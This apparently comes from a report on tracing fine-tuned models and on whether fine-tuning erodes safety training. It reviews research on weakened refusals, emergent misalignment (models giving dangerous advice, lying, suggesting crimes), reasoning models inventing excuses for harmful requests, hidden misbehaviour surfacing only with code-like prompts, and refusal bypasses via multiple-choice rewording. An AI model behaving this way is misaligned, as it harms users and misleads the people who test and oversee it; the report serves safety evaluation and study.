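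If the translation model beats the mathematics model by 0.5 on translation and equals it on mathematics, the score for the mathematics model as its parent is 0.5. The translation model might beat the original model by 0.5 on translation and 0.4 on mathematics. The score for the original as its parent would then be only 0.1, because improvement on two tasks suggests two rounds of fine-tuning. The score for the translation model as the parent of the mathematics model is −0.5.

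Ogawa and colleagues tried this on 25 trees of seven or nine models they had trained themselves. The test found the correct parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, and 56% of the time with similar examples that the models had not been trained on. Assuming that every model descended directly from the original was right 32% of the time. An outsider tracing a flaw would usually have to use similar examples, since modifiers rarely publish their data. In the trees that started from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with similar examples fell to 23%, worse than the simple assumption.

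The tester also has to know the original model and every task that anyone might have trained on, and must have every model in the tree.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, returning a shortlist of possible ancestors. Their method compares the suspect model's answers to many prompts with each candidate's answers. If one candidate's answers are closer than chance would explain, it goes on the shortlist, and the test repeats with the remaining candidates until none stands out. Given enough prompts, and under certain statistical assumptions, the shortlist should contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the shortlist contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

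This result is much better than 56%, but the question was easier. Qiu and colleagues do not determine which ancestor is the immediate parent, and their shortlist can include only models that are among the candidates. Each of their 455 test models had at most 3 billion parameters. They took the correct answers from links that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so any errors in those links affect the measured accuracy.

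For image generators, a tester may be able to identify the base model from the pictures alone. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) averages features over a set of images to get a fingerprint of the model that made them, then compares it with the fingerprints of known models. For lightly modified and merged models, the method identified the base model in 551 of 576 sets. For models heavily fine-tuned towards a particular style, it succeeded in 1 of 360. Changing only the decoder, which produces the final picture, switched the answer from one version of Stable Diffusion to another in all 24 sets.

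| Test | What the tester needs | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogawa and colleagues | Token probabilities from every model, and examples of each task | Correct parent in 74% of cases with the training data, 56% without | Known original, known tasks, no missing models, no merges |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from the suspect model and each candidate | Both ancestors on the shortlist in 96% of cases | Ancestors must be among the candidates; no direction of descent |
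| Chen and colleagues | A set of outputs, such as images | 551 of 576 image sets for light changes and merges, 1 of 360 for heavy style changes | Base model must be among the known ones |

Derived models are easier to trace with access to the weights. In the trees that Ogawa and colleagues built, comparing the weights revealed every link between parent and child, but not which of the two came first. Such a comparison is possible for open-weight models but usually not for a product available only online. Shang and colleagues suggest that an owner who suspects theft could first compare the models' behaviour and then obtain the weights through the courts.

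Even with full access, investigators cannot directly compare every pair of models, because 3.25 million models form more than 5 trillion pairs. They need a shortlist of pairs to compare, and the quickest way to make one is often to use the labels they are trying to check.

### Merged models and undeclared parents

A merged model has two or more parents, so it does not fit into a family tree that gives each model one parent. Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they measured family resemblance, and Ogawa and colleagues exclude them altogether. Qiu and colleagues allow for several ancestors, but they tested their method on chains of parents and grandparents, not on merges. Chen and colleagues include merges of image generators and cite earlier research by Horwitz and colleagues that recovered both parents of a merge from the weights.

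Merged models made up only 1.3% of downloads in the annotated group in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023, but their users have more work to do to trace a flaw. If somebody merges two models that are each merges of two others, the result has four grandparents, and a label that names only one parent leaves out the other parent and two of the grandparents. A flaw in any of these models may have survived, but averaging can weaken a behaviour that came from one side, so users can't be certain whether the merged model has the flaw without testing it.

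An undeclared parent causes a different error. The derived model appears to be an original, so the count of descendants omits it, and a search of the site for models affected by a flaw misses it. The search also misses the model's own descendants, even if each declares its parent correctly. One missing label near the top of the Granite tree could hide dozens of models from such a search.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

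A developer that discovers a serious flaw in a model can delete the model from Hugging Face, but that only prevents new downloads from that page. Copies that people have already downloaded still run, because they don't need to contact the developer. Fully fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions contain their own complete weights, so they also work after the original is deleted. An adapter still needs the original model, but anyone already using an adapter has a copy of it.

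Other people may also have uploaded the files elsewhere. Faisal describes five malicious repositories that users downloaded 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. Some of the files contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote access to a computer. One copy was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, when Faisal's article appeared. The danger came from malicious additions to the files rather than a flaw in a model's training, but in both cases a takedown does not remove copies that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere.

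Licences can help a little. Meta's terms for Llama require users to delete the model once Meta ends the licence, but Meta cannot see whether they do. A developer that asks for contact details can at least send a warning, but models that required users to share information about themselves made up only 1.2% of 2025 downloads in the group that Longpre and colleagues annotated. Even then, the developer's list covers only people who downloaded the model from its own page, so it would not include a clinic that took a quantised copy from a repackager.

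## Does a fine-tuned model keep the safety behaviour of the original?

A derived model can keep the original's flaws but lose its safeguards. People who fine-tune a model can weaken its safeguards by accident, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Anyone who wants to remove the safeguards trained into an open-weight model can do so cheaply, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023).

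### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues also tested fine-tuning without harmful intent, by training two models on popular public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about pictures. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

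| Model | Training data | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates for the same model differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. All five rates rose after one pass through the data. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. Both models lost more of their safety on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects.

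Both models date from 2023. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most versions came from short LoRA runs on 1,600 examples. The researchers sent each version 288 harmful requests and counted its refusals as weakened if the harmful-response rate had risen by at least 10 percentage points. By that measure, 84 versions had weaker refusals and the other 54 did not.

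The training data made most of the difference. The table covers the LoRA versions of seven of the models, with three runs for each model and dataset.

| Training data | What they contain | Runs with weakened refusals, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 |
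| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca trains a model to carry out varied instructions, while fine-tuning on GSM8K or MedQA trains it on one kind of question. The three GSM8K runs that weakened refusals all started from OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful-response rate rose by 23 to 35 points.

The clinic's model, Llama 3.1 8B, was one of the eight and had a harmful-response rate of 0.7% before fine-tuning. After LoRA training on mathematics or medical questions, the rate was between 0.3% and 1.4%, but after LoRA training on the instruction datasets it was between 34% and 59%. Full fine-tuning on the instruction datasets raised it to between 54% and 84%. Pairs of notes and summaries are more like training data for a single task than a collection of varied instructions, so these results are fairly encouraging for the clinic.

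These results do not guarantee that a fine-tuned model will stay safe, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in the same Llama model, and in Gemma-2-2B, after LoRA training on GSM8K. Cao and colleagues ran only 200 training steps and put adapters only on the attention matrices, so a longer or larger run might weaken safety more. Chance also affected their results. When they repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed, the harmful-response rates typically differed by about 5 points, and in one case by 26.

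*Self-Jailbreaking*, a 2025 paper, found that training on mathematics or code made reasoning models more compliant with harmful requests (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*). In the reasoning they wrote before answering, the models supplied innocent explanations that the user had never given. For example, a model asked for a way to steal customers' credit card details might suppose that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data was enough to prevent the problem.

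Some of the differences between studies may come from the measurements. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that similarly fine-tuned models vary, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that incoherent answers make safety judgements unreliable.

### Which examples do the damage?

Even within one dataset, some examples are much riskier than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a way to rank them. They first trained one copy of a model on unsafe material and another on human preferences for safe answers. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gave a "danger direction" and a "safety direction". They then calculated how a single training step on each example would change the weights, and scored the example as follows:

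*risk score = alignment of the change with the danger direction − its alignment with the safety direction*

Alignment runs from −1, for exactly opposite directions, to 1, for identical ones. If a change has an alignment of 0.3 with danger and 0.1 with safety, the score is 0.2. The method calculates this score for every weight matrix with an adapter and adds up the results.

To test the ranking, the researchers drew five groups of 1,000 examples from each dataset, ranging from the riskiest to the least risky, and trained a separate model on each group. The table shows these models' harmful-response rates for one version of the score.

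| Model and dataset | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Least risky group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

All the groups are the same size, so a modifier can't judge the risk from the number of examples. A filter for offensive or dangerous text would not help, because the examples are harmless to read. The ranking based on scores from Qwen3-8B also held for the larger Qwen3-32B, whose harmful-response rate ranged from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the least risky.

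It is less clear what makes an example risky. Cao and colleagues list several earlier findings that link risk to resemblance to harmful examples, statistical outliers, and similarity between the new data and the original safety training data. The experiments with risk scores used ten passes through the data, more than many modifiers would use, so the rates in the riskiest groups may be unusually high.

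### Eleven fine-tunes from Hugging Face

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which also proposes a repair patch, compares derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with the instruction-trained version of each model. Other people had published these derivatives, whereas laboratory experiments use fine-tuning recipes that the researchers chose. The paper's safety score is 100 minus the average harmful-response rate on five benchmarks. A second score is 100 minus the average rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

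| Fine-tuned model | Change in safety score | Change in acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| **From Llama-3.2-1B** | | |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| **From Qwen3-1.7B** | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 |
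| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 |

Three of the eleven models became safer, five lost about three points or less, and two lost around 14. Qwen3-1.7B-FC improved the most, but it also refused far more harmless requests, so it may simply have become more likely to refuse anything.

A model's name or stated purpose is a poor guide to its safety. The abliterated model, whose maker had tried to remove its refusals, lost fewer points than the code-instruct model.

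Han and Takahashi put the average safety loss in the Llama group at 4.9 points. That average includes the base model from before instruction training, which is not a fine-tune of the assistant. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points. Safety in the Qwen group improved by an average of 0.7 points.

These averages do not represent Hugging Face models as a whole. Han and Takahashi started from about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four models, favoured those with good documentation, and made the final selection by hand for variety. People who document their models well may also take more care over safety, which would make the sample safer than is typical. Including deliberately unsafe models has the opposite effect. All eleven models are also very small by current standards.

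Fine-tuning can also improve safety when that is its purpose. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to give psychologically informed refusals. The model became safer on SORRY-Bench, a separate test of harmful requests, including some reworded to get past a model's refusals.

### Narrow data, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them. The models then misbehaved far outside programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

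*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in two control experiments, one where the training answers contained secure code and one where they contained the insecure code but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. Neither programming data nor insecure code therefore seemed to be enough on its own to cause the effect.

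Later experiments produced the effect with training data on other topics. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained only on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and versions trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

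In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, 30 times per question. Between 16.7% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. The rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240, in versions trained on good advice about the same subjects.

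A very small adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues that produced it with rank-1 adapters and in models with under a billion parameters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four of the large models itscored after training on insecure code, including one with 397 billion parameters.

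The effect does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 points on the paper's own benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception, but it cites a 2025 experiment that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that, within an affected model, some questions produce far more misaligned answers than others.

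Rao and colleagues found that superficial features of the data can distort the results. In their first experiments, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further bad training could misalign the model again.

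### Misbehaviour that ordinary questions miss

A test of refusals can miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues also tested the misaligned model on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found that its answers had changed little, even though it gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

Testing with harmless questions may not be enough either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which made the test look more like the training data. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations could also still misbehave when prompts resembled code.

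In a simpler experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. One in five was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for normal dishes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The same problem affects one of the original controls. Models trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose had looked safe, but Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions also mentioned one.

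If the summaries are accurate, the clinic's data are closest to the good medical advice in the control experiments. Even with a few mistakes by tired doctors, they are very different from a dataset in which every answer is harmful. Still, some of the clinic's test questions should look like patient notes, because a problem learned from the notes might not appear in ordinary conversation.

### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

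Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning on harmless data might make a model forget its safety training. Another explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that begins "I can't" will probably refuse, and one that begins with the first item of a list will probably finish the list. Fine-tuning would then need to change only those first few words to undo the safety training.

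Cao and colleagues tested whether the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives inside the model. They used probes, simple formulas that classify a request from the model's intermediate results. They fitted the probes to each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions at two points:

- at the last token of the user's request;
- at the last token before the answer, after a few fixed formatting tokens.

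The separation measured at each point is the gap between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. For example, if the gap is 10 and the spread is 2, the separation is 5.

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of the original model's separation between harmful and harmless requests, even one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of it, compared with 87% for the others. The requests that a model complied with had also moved furthest towards the harmless side.

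These results count strongly against simple forgetting and fit the explanation about first words. The information that a request is harmful is still present, but it has less influence when the answer begins. That could also explain why the datasets differ so much. Alpaca trains a model to start helping with almost any request, while GSM8K mainly trains it to start solving mathematics problems.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals. Fine-tuning also disturbs information unrelated to harm at that point, since a probe for the length of the request lost separation there too. On requests from unfamiliar sources, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so the information survived slightly less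 well.

### Do safety and the new task compete for the same weights?

If safety behaviour and a new task depend on many of the same weights, improving one may disturb the other. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* gives this idea some support. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. Its safety rating (higher is safer) fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, rapid movement, then dropped below 1 when the weights were moving more slowly.

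The model therefore seems able to change to some extent before it loses much safety. A modifier who finds only a small loss of safety early in training can't assume that the loss will stay small. The pattern varied, though, as Llama 3.1 8B's safety declined in two phases on Dolly but more evenly on Alpaca.

The danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning, the same method as the Dolly training, while the safety direction came from preference training. Some of the movement towards danger may therefore reflect the general effects of supervised fine-tuning.

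Other measures of internal change predict safety poorly. Han and Takahashi compared the direction associated with refusals in each public fine-tune with the same direction in its original. The similarity between the two was only weakly related to the overall decline on their tests, which covered general ability as well as safety. In Sushi-Coder the two directions were nearly identical, yet its safety score fell by 13.5 points.

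Shared weights also do not make a loss of safety inevitable. In the experiments with risk scores, the same model, trained with the same method, had a harmful-response rate of 80% after fine-tuning on one group of Dolly examples and under 5% after fine-tuning on another. Any conflict between safety and the task must therefore depend heavily on the data.

### Has the model taken on a different character?

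During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including criminals and fictional villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice might shift the model towards one of these characters and away from the helpful assistant it learned to be in post-training. This would explain how training on bad advice about cars could lead a model to suggest robbing banks.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's intermediate results into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

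Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open-weight models. They strengthened a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without changing any weights, and raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where they ran that comparison. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. But it does not prove that fine-tuning works mainly through that feature, and only a fifth of their candidate features caused misalignment.

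Misalignment after fine-tuning does not seem to come only from losing safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Supervised training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. Because reward scores convey so little information, the bad character was probably already available in the model.

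The form of the data matters too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The content alone was not enough, though it is unclear from the experiment whether the question-and-answer layout or the machine-written style made the difference. The clinic's summaries are human-written, but they are paired with notes much as answers are paired with questions, so the finding is only partly reassuring for the clinic.

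A change of character explains emergent misalignment better than it explains the accidental loss of refusals. Nothing in Alpaca portrays a villain, yet fine-tuning on it weakened refusals in every run in the main experiment. The model trained on risky financial advice became broadly misaligned, but its answers to harmful requests hardly changed. The two problems can overlap, since Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad advice also weakened features linked to refusal. But a model can pass a test for one problem and still have the other, so the clinic would have to test for both.

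## Can the original model's test results be reused, and how reliable is a new test?

The clinic can reuse some of what the original developer published. The description of how the developer built the original model still holds, because later training cannot change it. The rest describes how the model behaved in tests before the clinic altered its weights, so those results may not hold for the clinic's model.

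| Original developer's evidence | Standing after fine-tuning | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, such as the number of layers | Still true unless the modifier changed the structure | Cite it |
| Pretraining data and their cut-off date | Still true, but no longer the whole of the training data | Cite it and describe its own notes |
| Measured behaviour, such as the harmful-response rate | Describes other weights | Measure it again |
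| Red-team results | Successful attacks may well still work; failed ones prove little | Try both kinds again |
| Limits on dangerous abilities | Need a new test or a specific argument | Argue from the content of its notes, or run a short test |
| Filters and monitoring | Often missing from the download | Set up and test its own |

A red team is a group of testers who act as attackers. If they found a prompt that gets past the original model's refusals, the clinic should assume that it works on the derived model too. Their failed attacks are weaker evidence about the derived model, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals. An attack might succeed on it even if a week of testing the original found nothing.

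A model's failure at a task is also weaker evidence about its abilities than a success would be. When a developer reports that a model failed at some dangerous task, the model may still have the ability, and a very small adapter can sometimes bring it out. The clinic's notes have almost nothing to do with biological weapons, but a company that fine-tunes the same model on virology papers needs a new test.

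The clinic still needs to measure refusals in its own model, although Cao and colleagues' results with medical questions were encouraging. It can reuse the developer's test materials even where it cannot reuse the results. It can also download the original weights and run both models through the same test. This is much more reliable than comparing a new score with the developer's published one, because small differences in how people run a test can change the score.

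### Testing the same model again

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured how much a safety score varies when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. With a side experiment, this produced 150 versions. They gave each version the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and used another language model to judge whether it fulfilled them.

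Changing only the random seed could make a large difference. With the same data and settings, one Llama version fulfilled 73% of the requests after four passes through Dolly and another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 of the 440 answers.

Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same version five times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the originals. One version refused a request to insult Asian students on one attempt and complied on another.

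Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no visible effect on the Mistral ones. Even for Llama, the score ranges across seeds at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with only one fine-tuned model might have reached the opposite conclusion.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly raised the score substantially in every case, so the main finding holds despite this variation. But the variation makes smaller differences less reliable, such as those between two repair methods or between a derived model and an original that is nearly as safe.

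The seed matters less for the clinic than for researchers, because the clinic will run one set of weights and can test exactly those. But if it fine-tunes again, even with the same notes and settings, it will get a different model and need a new test. The clinic can also fix the temperature. If its staff can change it, Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every temperature the staff could choose.

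A single score also doesn't show how harmful the answers are. When asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 out of 1 for toxicity. A Mistral model produced a list of insults that scored 0.90. SORRY-Bench's judge counted both requests as fulfilled.

Hosted models are harder to study. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harmful-response rate fell. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, but they could not see what these were. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the ten test questions on that subject. They finished the experiment without those questions. A modifier who tests a hosted model thoroughly may therefore break the provider's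 rules.

### When a one-letter answer counts as harmful

Three of the same researchers took part in a follow-up study, which argues that many experiments on fine-tuning and safety use arbitrary settings. A real modifier chooses settings that make the model good at its task, so Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured task accuracy alongside safety. They worked with:

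- four models, namely Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B;
- five datasets, namely Alpaca, GSM8K, multiple-choice school science questions (ARC), harder science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ);
- four LoRA settings, with rank 16 or 64 and adapters on either the query and value matrices or all the matrices in the layers;
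- 1,840 harmful requests from four collections.

Every combination ran for five passes, for a total of 80 runs and 400 versions to test. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe.

Accuracy rose throughout training for nearly every model and task. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes and then less common again. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average. A modifier would probably use the last version, since it was usually the most accurate. A safety test halfway through training would have overstated how often that version gives harmful answers.

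Fraser and colleagues had found no such recovery. In their experiments, harmful answers either became more common with further passes or stayed at the higher level. The two studies differed in their learning rates, their main judges and most of their models. Nobody has yet explained the recovery, so a modifier can't count on extra training to restore safety.

The table gives the harmful-response rate, as a percentage, of the most accurate version for each model and task. It leaves out Alpaca, whose open-ended answers have no simple measure of accuracy.

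| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures are misleading. Fine-tuning on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and some versions answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. When someone claimed to have killed a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence, a Llama model fine-tuned on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked that reply as unsafe too.

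Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, in their case GPT-2. High perplexity suggests that the answers may be incoherent and that somebody should read them before trusting the score.

An incoherent answer does not prove that the model is safe, either. A model that can only answer with a letter might still pick the letter beside the most dangerous option. They therefore suggest putting safety questions into the format of the task, and cite research by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions got past models' refusals.

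The clinic could have the same problem. A model fine-tuned only on notes and summaries might respond to any request with something like a summary, which an automatic judge might misclassify. A more useful test would put a dangerous instruction in a patient note, such as to give ten times the normal dose of a drug, and check whether the summary repeats it without comment.

The choice of benchmark can also change the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests chosen because they are clearly harmful.

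The choice of judge can also change the result. SORRY-Bench's own judge checks whether the model fulfilled the request, while Llama Guard checks whether the content is unsafe. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the fulfillment rate was generally higher than the unsafe-content rate, because models often gave harmless answers without refusing. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions as training went on. If a developer publishes a harmful-response rate without naming the benchmark and the judge, modifiers have little to compare their own results with.

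These experiments used only English and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effects may differ in other languages or larger models. But the measurement problems could affect any modifier who trains a model to answer in a restricted format.

### How many prompts does a test need?

Even with a perfect judge, a short test can miss a real change by chance. Suppose the original model answers 5% of harmful requests harmfully, and the clinic wants to know whether fine-tuning has raised the rate to 7%. A standard formula gives the number of prompts that each model has to answer:

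*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is 0.05 and *p₂* is 0.07. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which is called its power. The result is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 prompts per model.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the change. About 430 are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes more than 8,000. The clinic would have about a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% with SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts, and about a 72% chance with the 1,840 prompts in the second Canadian study.

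The clinic needs fewer prompts if it sends the same ones to both models and compares each pair of answers. Suppose fine-tuning turns 3% of the answers from safe to harmful and 1% from harmful to safe. The rate still rises from 5% to 7%, but about 780 prompts now give the same power, because the clinic can ignore the 96% of prompts on which the models agree. Random variation between runs creates extra disagreements, so the reduction may be smaller in practice.

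Sending the same 440 prompts five times shows how often a model gives a harmful answer to those requests, but unlike sending 2,200 different prompts, the repetition adds no information about other requests. More prompts also can't correct a faulty judge. If the judge treats single letters as harmful, a longer test gives a more precise result with the same error.

### Testing a thousand derived models

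Suppose 1,000 people have each fine-tuned the same original model, and each derived model has to answer 2,200 prompts, for a total of 2.2 million answers. If the models have 8 billion parameters and each answer is 500 tokens long, generating the answers at the slow speed assumed earlier would take about 100 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $200, or 20 cents per model. An automatic judge would add to this, but testing each model would probably still cost no more than the clinic's $1 fine-tuning run.

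Human review is far more expensive. At one minute per answer, reviewing one model takes 37 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $1,800 per model and $1.8 million for all 1,000. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and $37.95 to fine-tune it on Dolly. Human review would therefore cost roughly 50 to 100 times as much as those runs, and 1,800 times as much as the clinic's run.

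The most thorough evaluations involve more than reading a model's answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include red teams of human experts and studies in biological laboratories. The framework gives no prices for deep dives, but cheaper fine-tuning does not make them cheaper.

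Testing many models also produces many false alarms. If none of the 1,000 had changed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 50 of them, half as less safe and half as safer. About 25 modifiers would therefore look for a problem that does not exist. A stricter test would reduce that number but would need more prompts to keep the same power.

### Ways to test less

Repeating every test on every derived model is the simplest policy, and it requires no assumption about what fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Automated tests on one small model cost so little to run that the clinic has little reason to do less. Repeating every test becomes impractical when the evidence depends on experts. It also misses the same problems as the original tests. For example, a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its training data can pass the complete set.

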